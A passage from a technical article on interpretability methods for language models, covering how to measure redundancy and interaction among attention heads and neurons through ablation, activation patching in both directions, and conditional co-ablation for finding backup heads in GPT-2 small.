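Ye measured only accuracy, and the joint effect on accuracy can far exceed the sum of the single effects even when the components do not interact. Suppose a model scores the right answer higher by a margin of 3, and ten parts each add 0.4 to that margin. Removing one part leaves a margin of 2.6, so the answer is still right, but removing all ten leaves −1, so the answer is wrong. The single effects on accuracy sum to zero and the joint effect is 100 points, although the effects on the margin add up to the joint effect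 of 10 × 0.4 = 4.

Margins vary from prompt to prompt, so the fourth column of this table assumes that they follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, centered on the value in the second column. The last column gives the loss, in nats, for a choice between two answers with exactly the margin shown. The loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the right answer.

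| Parts removed | Margin | Accuracy if all prompts have this margin | Accuracy if margins vary | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 100% | 99.9% | 0.05 |
| 1 | 2.6 | 100% | 99.5% | 0.07 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 100% | 84.1% | 0.31 |
| 7 | 0.2 | 100% | 57.9% | 0.60 |
| 8 | −0.2 | 0% | 42.1% | 0.80 |
| 10 | −1.0 | 0% | 15.9% | 1.31 |

When margins vary, removing one part lowers accuracy by about 0.33 points, so the additive prediction for removing ten parts is a drop of 3.3 points. The actual drop is 84 points, about 25 times as much. That ratio is far larger than any reading of Ye's numbers gives, yet it comes from parts whose contributions simply add. Ye's result may well reflect real interaction, but accuracy alone is not enough to establish it.

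Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, provide a real example. Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, showed such models a picture of something like a blue strawberry and asked what color strawberries usually are. They then identified the heads that help the model answer from memory ("red") instead of from the picture. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen-VL model, setting all of these heads to zero changed 68.4% of the remembered answers to the color in the picture. For 85.5% of the answers that changed, removing any one head was not enough to change the answer. Removing single heads still lowered the logit margin by 0.2 to 1.7, so the heads had individual effects that did not show up in those answers. Losses of that size can add up to a changed answer without any interaction between the heads.

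A continuous measure avoids the sudden jump, but not every continuous measure is additive. In the table, removing one part raises the loss by 0.023 nats and removing ten raises it by 1.26, more than five times the sum of the ten individual increases. The loss changes little while the model is confident and rises steeply once it is not.

KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's predicted probabilities have moved overall, has a similar problem. For small changes, it grows with the square of the change in the logits. If ten heads push the logits equally in the same direction, removing all ten produces 100 times the divergence of removing one, which is ten times the sum of the individual effects, even if the heads don't interact. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), a study of sycophancy (a model's tendency to agree with its user), uses this measure. For the ten top-ranked heads, the joint effect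 was 0.96 times the sum of the individual effects for one type of sycophancy and between 1.27 and 1.48 times the sum for two others. The higher ratios could come from heads that act independently and push in similar directions just as easily as from heads that depend on one another, which is the paper's interpretation.

The logit margin is the safest default metric, because components add their outputs to the residual stream and the margin is close to a weighted sum of the stream's contents. LayerNorm rescaling and other forms of self-repair can still make a group's effect on the margin exceed the sum of its members' effects, but these are real responses inside the network rather than artifacts of the metric. Accuracy is also worth recording, since the margin can fall a long way without changing the model's answer.

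### Comparison with random groups

Removing a large enough group will break almost any behavior. A tester therefore has to show that removing the chosen group disrupts the behavior more than removing similar groups of arbitrary components.

Wang ran this comparison on induction, a model's ability to continue a sequence by copying what followed the same token earlier. Each prompt was a block of 128 random tokens followed by an exact repeat. Intact GPT-2 small had a loss of 12.61 nats on the first block, where nothing is predictable, and 0.21 on the second. The difference, about 12.4 nats, measures copying.

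Wang chose the group from the model's weights alone. For each pair of heads, Wang calculated the overlap between the directions that the earlier head writes to and those that the later head reads from, then used a standard algorithm to divide the resulting network into communities. One community of 30 heads contained all five of the known induction heads. Wang removed parts of this community by replacing the heads' outputs with average outputs, and compared each part with five random sets that matched its number of heads in each layer.

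| Heads removed | Copying lost | Median of random sets | Highest random set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five induction heads | 60.8% | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| Head 4.11 | 1.9% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| The other 24 heads | 13.5% | 5.6% | 36.1% |
| Head 4.11 and the other 24 | 72.9% | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| All 30 heads | 94.7% | 1.9% | 4.9% |

Head 4.11 passes each token information about the previous one, which induction heads need. Removing it reduces performance by 1.9%, and removing the other 24 heads reduces it by 13.5%, so the additive prediction for all 25 is 15.4%. The actual reduction is 72.9%, nearly five times as much. Wang attributes this to redundancy, and the random sets make general damage to the model an unlikely explanation. Some of the excess could still come from using loss as the measure, since loss on the second block stays low until the right token has lost most of its lead over other tokens.

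Dividing the same community differently reverses the sign of the difference between the group's effect and the sum of its parts' effects. Removing the five induction heads has an effect of 60.8%, and removing the remaining 25 has an effect of 72.9%. These sum to 133.7%, but removing all 30 together has an effect of only 94.7%. A model can't lose much more than all of its copying ability, so if two parts each account for most of it, removing both will always have a smaller effect than the sum of their separate effects. Comparing the group with the sum is most informative when the parts have small effects.

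Removing the other 24 heads reduces performance by 13.5%, but removing one of the five random sets reduced it by 36.1%, so the effect of that group on its own is not unusual. Five random sets are too few in any case. If the chosen group were no different from a random one, it would still have a larger effect than all five one time in six. Lowering that chance to one in twenty takes 19 random sets.

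In some models, removing random groups can't settle the question. In GPT-Neo-125M, removing random heads from the same layers destroyed 97.1% of copying, and Wang treats that model's result as a caveat and not as evidence. In Pythia-2.8B, the community contained 443 of the model's 1,024 heads, including more than half of the heads in 17 layers, so a random set from the same layers had to include 222 of the community's own heads. Removing these sets destroyed 90.5% of copying, against 97.1% for the community. Removing random sets drawn only from other heads destroyed 2.9%, but those sets came from different layers, so the comparison did not control for depth.

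Random sets can match a group in size and depth and still do much less general damage. Wang also removed the 1,000 neurons in Pythia-160m whose outputs were best aligned with the induction heads. This destroyed 37.1% of copying, while removing matched random sets destroyed 5.1%. But it also raised the loss on ordinary text by 1.42 nats, compared with 0.09 for the random sets, so part of the difference in copying may come from general damage. The same experiment in GPT-2 small is more convincing. Removing the aligned neurons reduced copying by 19.5% and raised the loss on ordinary text by 0.11 nats, compared with 0.1% and 0.05 nats for the random sets. To match damage, a tester can draw many random sets, make some of them larger, and keep those that raise the loss on ordinary text by about as much as the chosen group does.

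Disrupting a random group of components sometimes does more damage than disrupting a group chosen because it looks meaningful. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) ranks the 324 attention heads in a model of gene activity by how well their attention matches known relationships between genes. The model's performance did not depend on the top-ranked heads, since scrambling the attention of the top ten left its score practically unchanged at 0.703. Removing 20 random heads caused a tiny but statistically significant drop, to 0.697.

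### Many copies or one code spread over many units

When removing single units has no effect but removing the whole group has a large effect, the group could contain many copies of one computation or one computation spread over many different units. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (Oskin, 2026) includes a test that distinguishes these two cases.

Oskin built a 125-million-parameter transformer whose MLP units compute simple logical combinations. One kind, the intersection unit, multiplies two numbers between 0 and 1, so it is active only when both things it detects are present. Setting any one intersection unit to zero typically had almost no effect on the loss, but setting all of them to zero in every layer raised the loss by 0.65 nats, roughly halving the probability of the correct next token.

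This contrast does not establish an interaction. A model of this size has about 18,000 such units, and if each contributed an equal, independent share, removing one would raise the loss by less than 0.00004 nats, which almost any experiment would fail to distinguish from zero. Testing whether the group's effect exceeds the sum of the single effects would require measuring that sum precisely enough that thousands of tiny errors did not obscure the difference.

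For each token, the intersection units in a layer together add a list of 768 numbers to the residual stream. In a more informative next step, Oskin replaced this contribution with an approximation built from r fixed patterns, each scaled up or down from token to token. Raising r, the rank of the approximation, until the loss recovers shows how many patterns are enough.

This identifies copies because of how the units' outputs add up. If unit i has activity aᵢ(t) at token t and writes a fixed pattern wᵢ, the layer's contribution is the sum of aᵢ(t)wᵢ over all units. When 180 units are copies with the same activity a(t), the sum is a(t) times a single combined pattern, so one pattern is enough to describe it however many copies there are. When the units respond to different things, their activities vary separately, and describing the sum generally takes many patterns.

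In the first layer, four patterns restored 95% of the effect. Oskin estimates that about 180 units shared each underlying computation, and for each computation the activity of a single unit correlated with it above 0.9. In layers 9 and 10, recovery took about 256 patterns. Each computation there was spread over 15 to 40 units, and the best single unit had a correlation of only 0.4 to 0.7. One of these computations involved 21 units and responded to clause and sentence boundaries, at words such as "But", "If" and "When".

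Removing one component at a time can't distinguish redundant copies from units that jointly encode something. Removing one of 180 copies leaves 179, and removing one of 30 units that share a code leaves most of the code in place, so the effect is close to zero in both cases. The group's total effect doesn't distinguish them either, since it could be the same for both.

The test's figure of 256 is better read as an upper limit than as a count of the patterns the model uses. The strongest pattern in each layer accounted for 74–90% of the variation in the units' output, but restoring it in layer 10 recovered only 3.7% of the effect. If the approximation adds the strongest patterns first, as this result suggests, it may have to include many irrelevant ones before it reaches a few weak ones that matter. A low rank shows that units carry the same information, but one of them may not be enough,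 because the later layers may need the combined strength of all the copies. Oskin's results also come from a single training run of an unusual architecture, though the test would work on ordinary MLP neurons.

### States the model never meets

A more basic objection to every experiment in this section is that removing a large group can put the network into a state that no real input produces. Its behavior in that state may be weak evidence of how it normally works.

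*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that even small interventions can move a network outside its normal states. Suppose the normal values of two numbers inside a network fill a disk of radius r. One input puts the network at the right-hand edge of the disk, and another puts it at the top. Taking the first number from the first input and the second number from the other gives a point √2 × r from the center, which is outside the disk. In an n-dimensional ball, combining n inputs this way can reach a distance of √n × r, so taking 100 numbers from 100 different inputs could put the network ten times as far from the center as its normal states extend. The paper also reports that three widely used interventions moved real networks away from their normal states.

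Such a departure is harmless if the later layers ignore its direction. It does damage when the unnatural state activates a pathway the network does not use on normal inputs, because the output may then change as the tester predicted but for the wrong reason. Whether this matters depends on the claim. The claim that the model fails without these heads can be true even if the failure involves an unusual pathway, but the claim that these heads normally back each other up may then be false.

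Matched random groups are the main protection against the general form of this objection. If removing 30 arbitrary heads from the same layers leaves copying almost intact, the number of heads removed does not by itself explain the loss of copying. Random groups help less against a pathway that opens only when this particular group is removed. To test for that, a tester can repeat the removal, replacing the heads' activity with zeros, with averages and with activity from a single real input. These replacements alter the network's state in different ways, so an excess that appears with all three is unlikely to come from one peculiar state.

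It also helps to measure how far a removal shifts the network's states from normal. Grant and colleagues compared altered states with normal ones, using the distance between two samples of normal states as a baseline. Making the same comparison in the layers after the removed group would show whether removing the chosen group disturbs the network more than removing the random groups does.

Finally, researchers should report the parts of the score separately wherever possible. When Wang removed the whole community from GPT-2 small, the loss on the first block of random tokens fell only from 12.61 to 12.41 nats, while the loss on the repeated block rose from 0.21 to 11.76. The model had stopped copying but was otherwise no worse at handling random text. In GPT-2 large, removing a community of 184 heads reduced the copying measure by 108.5%, but it also raised the loss on the first block from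 12.56 to 14.73 nats and the loss on ordinary text by 4.8 nats. That model was failing at much more than copying, so its larger percentage is weaker evidence of a copying mechanism.

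## Testing removal and restoration together

Removal tests (noising) start from a working model, disrupt components singly or in groups, and measure what breaks. Restoration tests (denoising) start from a run in which the behavior is absent and measure what brings it back. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that the two tests are not symmetric. Noising shows which components are necessary to maintain a behavior, while denoising shows which are sufficient to restore it. A component can have a large effect in one test and appear inert in the other.

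### One pair of prompts, two directions

The normal prompt is the earlier IOI example, in which Mary and John go to the store and John gives someone a drink. The altered prompt replaces every name: "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to". The score on both prompts is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". It should be close to zero on the altered prompt, which contains neither name.

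Noising head 9.9, one of the name movers, takes three steps:

1. Run the model on the altered prompt and save the head's output.
2. Run the model on the normal prompt, substituting the saved output for the head's own, and let every later component respond.
3. Subtract the margin in this run from the margin in an ordinary run on the normal prompt.

Denoising swaps the prompts. The tester saves the head's output on the normal prompt, inserts it into a run on the altered prompt, and measures how far the margin rises above its value on the altered prompt without the insertion.

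Vaidyanathan and colleagues noised and denoised every head in GPT-2 small on 1,000 such pairs. Noising head 9.9 lowers the margin by only 0.29, while denoising it raises the margin by 2.58. Noising head 5.5, an induction head that helps the model detect the repeated name, lowers the margin by 1.08, while denoising it raises the margin by only 0.02.

A case with two parts, A and B, shows how noising and denoising differ. Noising A produces a run in which A is altered and B is normal. Denoising B produces the same mixed state. The tests differ only in that noising compares this state with the normal run, while denoising compares it with the altered run. If A and B can replace each other, the mixed state still gives the normal score, so noising finds no loss and denoising finds a full recovery. If the behavior needs both parts, the mixed state gives the altered score, so noising finds the full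 loss and denoising finds no recovery.

Head 9.9 resembles the first case. When a tester noises it, other heads still write "Mary", and the heads that suppress "Mary" suppress it less. When a tester restores head 9.9 in the altered run, it writes "Mary" where nothing else does. Head 5.5 resembles the second case. It helps mark "John" as the repeated name, which is useful only if both "Mary" and "John" are available to later heads.

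Denoising can mislead because restoring a late component also restores the effects of earlier ones. Heimersheim and Nanda describe an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer recognizes the combination. If the altered prompt consists of random words, noising finds the head, the neuron and both input words. Denoising finds only the neuron, because its restored output already reflects everything before it. A component that restores a behavior by itself may therefore be only the last step in a long chain.

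The second problem arises when the altered prompt makes the model score the wrong answer far above the right one. Any substitution that damages the model and brings these scores closer together will then raise the margin (the right answer's score minus the wrong answer's), which looks like partial restoration. Checking the two scores separately distinguishes this damage from real restoration.

### Sorting connections into gates

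Chen and colleagues turned the two-part argument into a method for sorting the connections in a circuit. They call each connection, such as the route from one head's output to another head's input, an edge. A gate is a receiving component together with the edges that feed it. Of the three gate types introduced earlier, an AND gate requires all of its edges, an OR gate requires any one of them, and in an ADDER gate each edge adds its share.

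Their first corollary is that noising recovers complete AND and ADDER gates but not complete OR gates, and denoising recovers complete OR and ADDER gates but not complete AND gates. Running both therefore sorts the edges:

| In the noising circuit? | In the denoising circuit? | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | AND |
| No | Yes | OR |
| Yes | Yes | ADDER |
| No | No | Not part of the circuit |

The two circuits must contain about the same number of edges for this to work. If the noising circuit is much larger, it will include weak ADDER edges that the denoising circuit leaves out, and the comparison will mislabel them as AND. Chen and colleagues compared a 100-edge noising circuit with denoising circuits of 60 to 140 edges and found that the sorting was most reliable when the sizes were close.

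What a search misses also depends on how it works. Chen and colleagues tested three kinds, all of which normally use noising:

- ACDC removes edges one after another and makes a removal permanent if the output barely changes. At an OR gate with two edges, it discards the first it tries. The second then becomes essential, so the search keeps it. The order of the search decides which edge survives.
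- EdgePruning learns which edges to keep while favoring small circuits. It also tends to keep one edge of an OR gate, and the choice depends on its starting values.
- EAP estimates every edge's effect from gradients with all the other edges intact, so it finds neither.

A second corollary generalizes the toy example of a faithful but incomplete circuit. The smallest circuit that best reproduces the behavior needs every AND and ADDER edge but only one edge from each OR gate. The smallest circuit whose removal does the most damage needs every OR and ADDER edge but only one edge from each AND gate.

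The experiments used GPT-2 small on three tasks: IOI, naming a year later than a given one, and choosing between words such as "themselves" and "herself". Circuits ranged from 100 to 5,000 edges. Removing a circuit found with both noising and denoising reduced task performance more than removing a circuit of the same size found with noising alone. The difference was largest for EAP, which misses OR gates altogether.

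The combined circuits were also more reproducible. Chen and colleagues generated 30 circuits from different random seeds and counted the edges that differed between pairs of circuits. For 5,000-edge IOI circuits from EdgePruning, pairs of noising-only circuits differed on about 510 more edges than pairs of combined circuits. For EAP, the gap was only about 15 edges, as expected, because EAP never chooses arbitrarily between OR edges.

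One test of the labels was to remove one or two edges that feed the same component. Removing two AND edges did about as much damage as removing one, while removing two ADDER edges did significantly more damage than removing one. Removing a single OR edge did little, but this follows partly from the definition, since an edge is labeled OR because noising it has little effect.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that combining the two directions makes no significant difference to faithfulness, and they describe their contribution as largely theoretical. Their second corollary predicts this result for searches that already keep one edge per OR gate. The exception is EAP, whose combined circuits were clearly more faithful in their detailed results. Completeness matters more when looking for hidden backups, and combining the directions does improve it.

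Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, used the combined method on two larger models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, to track circuits during further training. Even on a task the model had already mastered, many critical components changed, and attention components shifted more than MLP components. A tester would therefore need to repeat the sorting after fine-tuning.

### Where both directions fail

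Running both tests still misses the earlier mechanism in which any two of four parts suffice. Neither removing nor restoring a single part has an effect, so all four parts fall into the bottom row of the sorting table. Treating the mechanism as an OR of six ANDs does not help if a single neuron computes it, because the network then has no intermediate components for the six pairs.

A step-by-step search such as ACDC finds some of the parts but labels them wrongly. Suppose it tries parts 1 to 4 in order. In the noising direction, it discards parts 1 and 2, because the two remaining parts are enough to keep the behavior, and then keeps parts 3 and 4. In the denoising direction, restoring part 1 changes nothing, so the search discards it and leaves it restored. Restoring any other part now switches the behavior on, so the search keeps parts 2, 3 and 4. When the two results are compared, parts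 3 and 4 are labeled ADDER, part 2 OR and part 1 irrelevant, although all four have the same role.

Detecting this mechanism requires restoring components in pairs or removing them in threes. In a model with 144 attention heads, there are 10,296 pairs to restore or 487,344 groups of three to remove.

### Measuring the gap between the two tests

Gates sort components into a few types, but most real components fall somewhere between them. Vaidyanathan and colleagues instead measure how far the two tests disagree, which takes four runs:

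- the normal prompt, with nothing changed: Y(normal)
- the normal prompt, with the component's altered output: Y(noised)
- the altered prompt, with the component's normal output: Y(denoised)
- the altered prompt, with nothing changed: Y(altered)

The noising effect is Y(normal) − Y(noised), and the denoising effect is Y(denoised) − Y(altered). The interaction term is the first minus the second:

INT = Y(normal) − Y(noised) − Y(denoised) + Y(altered).

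It measures how much the component's effect depends on the bypass, which is everything else in the residual stream at the point where the component writes to it. All components share the same unmodified runs, so testing 144 heads takes 290 runs per prompt pair.

The table gives average results for five heads in the IOI circuit. Ranks run from the most helpful of the 144 heads to the most harmful. Discrepancies of 0.01 are due to rounding.

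| Head | Noising effect (rank) | Denoising effect (rank) | INT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 (name mover) | 0.29 (12) | 2.58 (1) | −2.28 |
| 9.6 (name mover) | −0.47 (142) | 1.09 (2) | −1.56 |
| 5.5 (induction) | 1.08 (2) | 0.02 (19) | 1.06 |
| 8.6 (S-inhibition) | 1.21 (1) | −0.02 (133) | 1.24 |
| 10.7 (negative name mover) | −1.25 (144) | −1.61 (144) | 0.37 |

Head 9.6, which looked harmful when removed alone, ranks second under denoising. Head 8.6 ranks near the bottom under denoising, although removing it does more damage than removing any other head. The four backups that most resemble name movers rank 4–12 under denoising but 15–128 under noising. So a tester should call a component individually inert only if removing it and restoring it both have little effect.

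A negative INT suggests that other components can substitute for the one tested, as in an OR gate. A positive INT often means the component needs others to be active, as in an AND gate. But head 10.7 also has a positive INT, and it lowers the correct answer's score in both tests, so the sign alone does not identify a component's role. An INT of zero does not rule out a joint mechanism, since it is zero for every part of the two-of-four mechanism.

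These averages also hide a lot of variation across prompt pairs. For 22 of the 26 heads in the circuit, the standard deviation of the denoising effect was larger than the average effect.

### Why similar prompts hide interactions

The size of INT depends on the prompts as well as the network. Let δ_M be the change in the component's output between the two prompts, and δ_B the change in the bypass. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that

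INT = δ_Mᵀ H δ_B,

where H is a matrix of second derivatives, averaged over the states between the four runs. It describes how sharply the later layers' response curves. It follows that

|INT| ≤ |δ_M| × |δ_B| × (the greatest curvature between the four runs).

Suppose a component and its bypass each supply one number, x and y, and the later layers compute x + y + xy. Both numbers are 0 on the altered prompt and d on the normal prompt. The noising effect is d + d², the denoising effect is d, and INT is d². When d is 1, the noising effect is twice the denoising effect. When d is 0.1, the effects are 0.11 and 0.10, so the interaction almost disappears even though the network is the same.

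Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared the order in which noising and denoising rank the heads, using a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. In GPT-2 small, the results for four pairs of prompts were:

| Task | Change in the altered prompt | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | One word switches between singular and plural | 0.996 |
| IOI | The two names swap places | 0.919 |
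| Greater-than (naming a later year) | The starting year's last two digits become 01 | 0.513 |
| IOI | Three new names replace the old ones | 0.509 |

Agreement was even lower in larger models, falling to 0.15 for IOI with new names in GPT-2 medium and 0.10 for greater-than in GPT-2 XL.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute the pattern to the similarity of the prompts. But similarity of wording is a poor guide, since the greater-than prompts differ only in two digits. It may matter more whether the altered prompt still requires the computation the mechanism performs. Swapping two names leaves a repeated name for the model to detect, but using three different names does not. Likewise, a starting year that ends in 01 rules out almost no end years.

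The choice of altered prompt can change which gate a mechanism resembles. The earlier neuron with an S-shaped response has a resting input of −4 and two parts that each add 8 on the normal prompt. If both parts are silent on the altered prompt, they look interchangeable, as before. But if each part contributes −8 on the altered prompt, combining one normal part with one altered part gives a total input of −4 and an output of 0.02, so both parts look necessary. An altered prompt whose correct answer is the opposite can thus hide the fact that either part is enough.

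For exploration, Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small changes to the prompt, because they isolate what each component represents. For example, changing "The Colosseum is in" to "The Louvre is in" locates the components that process the landmark, while translating the sentence into Italian locates those that represent its language.

That advice suits a search for one specific piece of information, but it can hinder a search for joint mechanisms. With the swapped names, none of the four induction heads ranks in the top 26 under noising, though one of them, head 5.5, ranks second with three new names. A tester should therefore try at least two altered prompts, one that changes the answer and one that removes the conditions for the behavior.

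### Interactions between pairs and groups

The interaction term compares one component with everything else, so it does not show which other components are involved. For that, Vaidyanathan and colleagues noise components together. As in the earlier group tests, the effect of a group is the sum of its members' single effects plus the interactions within every subgroup of two or more. They split each single effect further, into a denoising effect and an INT:

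D(S) = Σ denoising effects + Σ INT + Σ interactions among members.

The last sum has too many terms to measure individually, because a group of 26 heads has more than 67 million subgroups of two or more. But a tester can measure the interaction between any two heads, or between two whole groups by treating each as a single component.

INT equals the pairwise interaction between a component and its bypass, multiplied by −1. The pairwise interaction defined earlier is positive for interchangeable parts and negative when both are needed, so INT is negative in the first case and positive in the second.

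Removing head 8.6 lowers the margin by 1.21 when head 5.5 is intact but by only 0.71 when head 5.5 has already been removed, an interaction of −0.50. Head 8.6 depends on information that head 5.5 supplies, so the second removal partly repeats the damage of the first. The interaction is negative for all 36 pairs that combine an S-inhibition head with a head that supplies information about the repeated name.

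Removing head 10.2, one of the backups, lowers performance by 0.05 when head 9.9 is intact and by 0.20 when it is missing, an interaction of +0.15. MLP layers 1 and 2 show the same pattern in the greater-than task. Removing them separately lowers performance by 0.37 and 0.52, but removing both lowers it by 1.11, or 0.22 more than the sum. Replacing the layers' output with their output on a single altered prompt, instead of an average, gave a similar excess of 0.19.

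However, a positive interaction does not always mean redundancy. Heads 8.6 and 10.7 have the largest positive value among the S-inhibition pairs, +0.63, but neither performs the other's function. Head 10.7 suppresses the right answer, and removing head 8.6 cuts that harm by about half. Before calling a pair redundant, a tester should check that each member helps the behavior when the other is missing.

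### Removing 26 heads does more damage than removing 144

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also treated the 26 heads of the IOI circuit as one group and the other 118 as another. To remove a head, they replaced its output with the output it produced on the sentence with three new names.

| Heads removed | Fall in the margin |
|---|---|
| The 118 heads outside the circuit | 1.44 |
| The 26 heads in the circuit | 4.75 |
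| All 144 heads | 3.68 |

Removing every head does less damage than removing only the circuit in 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs. The 118 other heads help the model when the circuit is intact, but once the circuit is removed, removing them too raises the margin by 1.08. The interaction between the two groups is −2.52.

If the intact margin was close to the 3.56 that Wang and colleagues measured on similar sentences, removing the circuit would have taken it to about −1.2, so the model favored "John". Removing all the heads would have taken it to about −0.1, which is almost no preference, as expected when every head's output comes from a sentence containing neither name. These margins suggest that the larger fall, from removing the circuit, reflects an active push toward the wrong answer rather than a greater loss of information.

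Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, had seen something similar when they removed connections instead of heads. On both the IOI and greater-than tasks, removing the circuit did more damage than removing the complete model when the replacement values came from a similar sentence, but not when they were zeros.

The IOI result shows that the effects of components in a large group can offset one another, so removing the whole group may change little even if removing a subgroup would change a lot. This makes it unsafe to search a network by removing half of it, ruling out that half if little changes, and then dividing the other half. Like many search methods, this shortcut relies on the assumption that removing more components does at least as much damage.

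The same problem affects methods that start with the full network and delete components until the behavior breaks. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, call a test of faithfulness monotonic if adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. They prove that, under a monotonic test, deleting one component at a time ends with a circuit that would become unfaithful if any component or group of components were removed. Without monotonicity, the search can stop while a group of components could still be removed together.

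Suppose a circuit has three parts. The first computes the right answer, and the other two add errors that cancel exactly. Removing any one part breaks the circuit, so all three seem essential when tested one at a time. But removing the two canceling parts together leaves the right answer intact.

Hadad and colleagues also describe conditions that guarantee monotonicity. The circuit must match the model across a continuous range of inputs, and across a range of replacement values that covers the values those inputs can produce and arbitrary combinations of those values. Proving these properties is slow. On a small image classifier, finding one circuit took about 50 minutes with a guarantee for inputs alone and 90 minutes with a guarantee for replacement values alone, compared with less than a second for ordinary sampling. Current verification tools cannot do this for the largest models.

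## Finding the backups of a known mechanism

Testing groups takes far fewer runs when the tester already knows some of the components behind a behavior. In GPT-2 small, for example, the tester can remove the three name movers and check the other 141 heads one at a time, instead of testing all 10,296 pairs. Wang and colleagues found the IOI backups in roughly this way. Gong and colleagues generalized this into a procedure called conditional co-ablation and measured how well it works.

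### The procedure

Call the known components the primary set P. Every other component is a candidate.

1. Run the intact model on prompts that produce the behavior, and save the logits for the next token.
2. Remove each candidate alone and record how the logits change.
3. Remove all of P together and save the new logits.
4. With P still removed, remove each candidate again, one at a time, and record how the logits change from those saved in step 3.
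5. Rank the candidates by growth:

growth(u) = size of u's effect with P removed − size of u's effect with P present.

Gong and colleagues use a measure of size that doesn't require knowing the right answer, unlike the change in the logit margin. An earlier version of their paper defines it as the variance of the changes in the logits, with each token weighted by its probability in the intact model. Raising every logit equally doesn't change the model's predictions, and its size is zero because the changes don't vary. The weights are the same in steps 2 and 4, so a head that changes the logits by the same amounts in both states has a growth of zero.

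For N components, the procedure takes about 2N + 1 passes through the prompts. For the heads of GPT-2 small, that is 289 passes, compared with about 10,000 for testing every pair. With 48 prompts, the procedure took a few seconds on one GPU for GPT-2 small and about two minutes for a model with 1.3 billion parameters.

### What the growth adds up

Suppose heads A and B are the known primaries and head C is a candidate. Removing them in every combination gives these results:

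| Heads removed | Margin | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 0 |
| A | 2.8 | 0.2 |
| B | 2.7 | 0.3 |
| C | 3.0 | 0 |
| A and B | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| A and C | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| B and C | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| A, B and C | 0.5 | 2.5 |

Removing C from the intact model has no effect on the margin, but removing it after A and B lowers the margin by 1.8, from 2.3 to 0.5.

The interaction between A and C is 0.4 − 0.2 − 0 = 0.2, and that between B and C is 0.4 − 0.3 − 0 = 0.1. The single effects sum to 0.5, and so do the three pairwise interactions. Subtracting both from the joint effect of all three heads gives a three-way interaction of 2.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1.5. The interactions that involve C add up to 0.2 + 0.1 + 1.5 = 1.8, which equals the growth, and a search limited to pairs would have found only 0.3 of it.

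Gong and colleagues prove that the change in a candidate's effect always equals this sum. A group's effect is the sum of the interactions within all its subgroups, so subtracting the effect of removing P from the effect of removing P and u together leaves the interactions within subgroups that contain u. Subtracting the effect of removing u alone then leaves the interactions within subgroups that contain both u and at least one member of P. Each candidate needs only two measurements, even though the number of these subgroups roughly doubles with each component added to P.

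Interactions can cancel in this sum, as in any other. The growth in an effect's size can also differ from the change in the effect itself. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues removed the name movers, the measured effect of removing head 11.2 went from −0.36 to 0.24. The effect changed by 0.60, but its size fell by 0.12, so a ranking based on the size of the margin effect would have placed this head low. Gong and colleagues' measure also includes the other possible next tokens, and head 11.2 ranked first in the earlier version of their paper.

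### Why the intact model may not reveal a backup

A second proof concerns a backup that is completely dormant until the primaries fail. In the intact model, its output is zero, removing it changes nothing, and a gradient method gives it no importance. An irrelevant component can produce the same measurements, so any score calculated from them one component at a time must be equal for both. Removing the primaries distinguishes the two components, because only the backup's effect then grows.

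The proof covers only scores computed from quantities that are the same for both components. The components' weights and the tokens they attend to may differ even when both are dormant. Real backups are also rarely completely dormant. Head 10.6 contributes little to the answer in the intact model, but it already directs 29% of its attention to the right name.

### How well it finds the IOI backups

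Gong and colleagues removed the three name movers, ranked the other 141 heads by growth, and compared the ranking with the eight documented backups. They scored the ranking by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

Conditional co-ablation reached 0.941. The best attribution method applied to the intact model reached 0.815. It computes gradients repeatedly, blocking a different layer's path each time, so that opposing effects are less likely to cancel. Ranking heads by their effect with the name movers removed, without subtracting their effect in the intact model, gave 0.758. This ranking also favors heads that matter a great deal in both states.

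The task is easier than it looks from these figures, because all eight backups are in the last three of the model's twelve layers. Ranking the heads by layer number alone would give an AUC of 0.90. Even at an AUC of 0.941, about eight of the 133 other heads rank above each backup on average. Ranking only the 33 candidates in the last three layers would be a harder test.

A control experiment shows that the ranking depends on removing the name movers and that the method does more than favor late heads. Gong and colleagues instead removed other sets of heads, matched to the name movers in depth, effect on the behavior and how far they shifted the output. The AUC fell to 0.40 ± 0.13, no better than guessing.

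LayerNorm rescaling does not explain the result either. When Gong and colleagues held LayerNorm's divisors at their values in the intact model, the AUC rose to 0.983. The documented backups kept about 80% of their growth, while the average growth of the other heads fell below zero. Rescaling had made unrelated heads look more important after the removal, so holding the divisors fixed is worthwhile whenever the software allows it.

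Two simpler measurements do about as well on this task. Co-activation, which ranks heads by how closely the strength of their output rises and falls with that of the name movers, had an AUC of 0.93. Ranking heads by how strongly they attended to the right name at the end of the sentence gave 0.96 in the earlier version of the paper. Both measurements work without removing anything because the IOI backups are not truly dormant. The attention measurement requires knowing what a name mover attends to, and a tester may not know the equivalent for another mechanism. Co-activation cannot distinguish heads that substitute for the name movers from heads that oppose them, and its top eight heads included both negative name movers.

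### Do the selected heads carry out the repair?

Gong and colleagues ran three further tests on the eight highest-ranked heads, because agreement with a list of known backups does not establish that the selected heads keep the behavior going.

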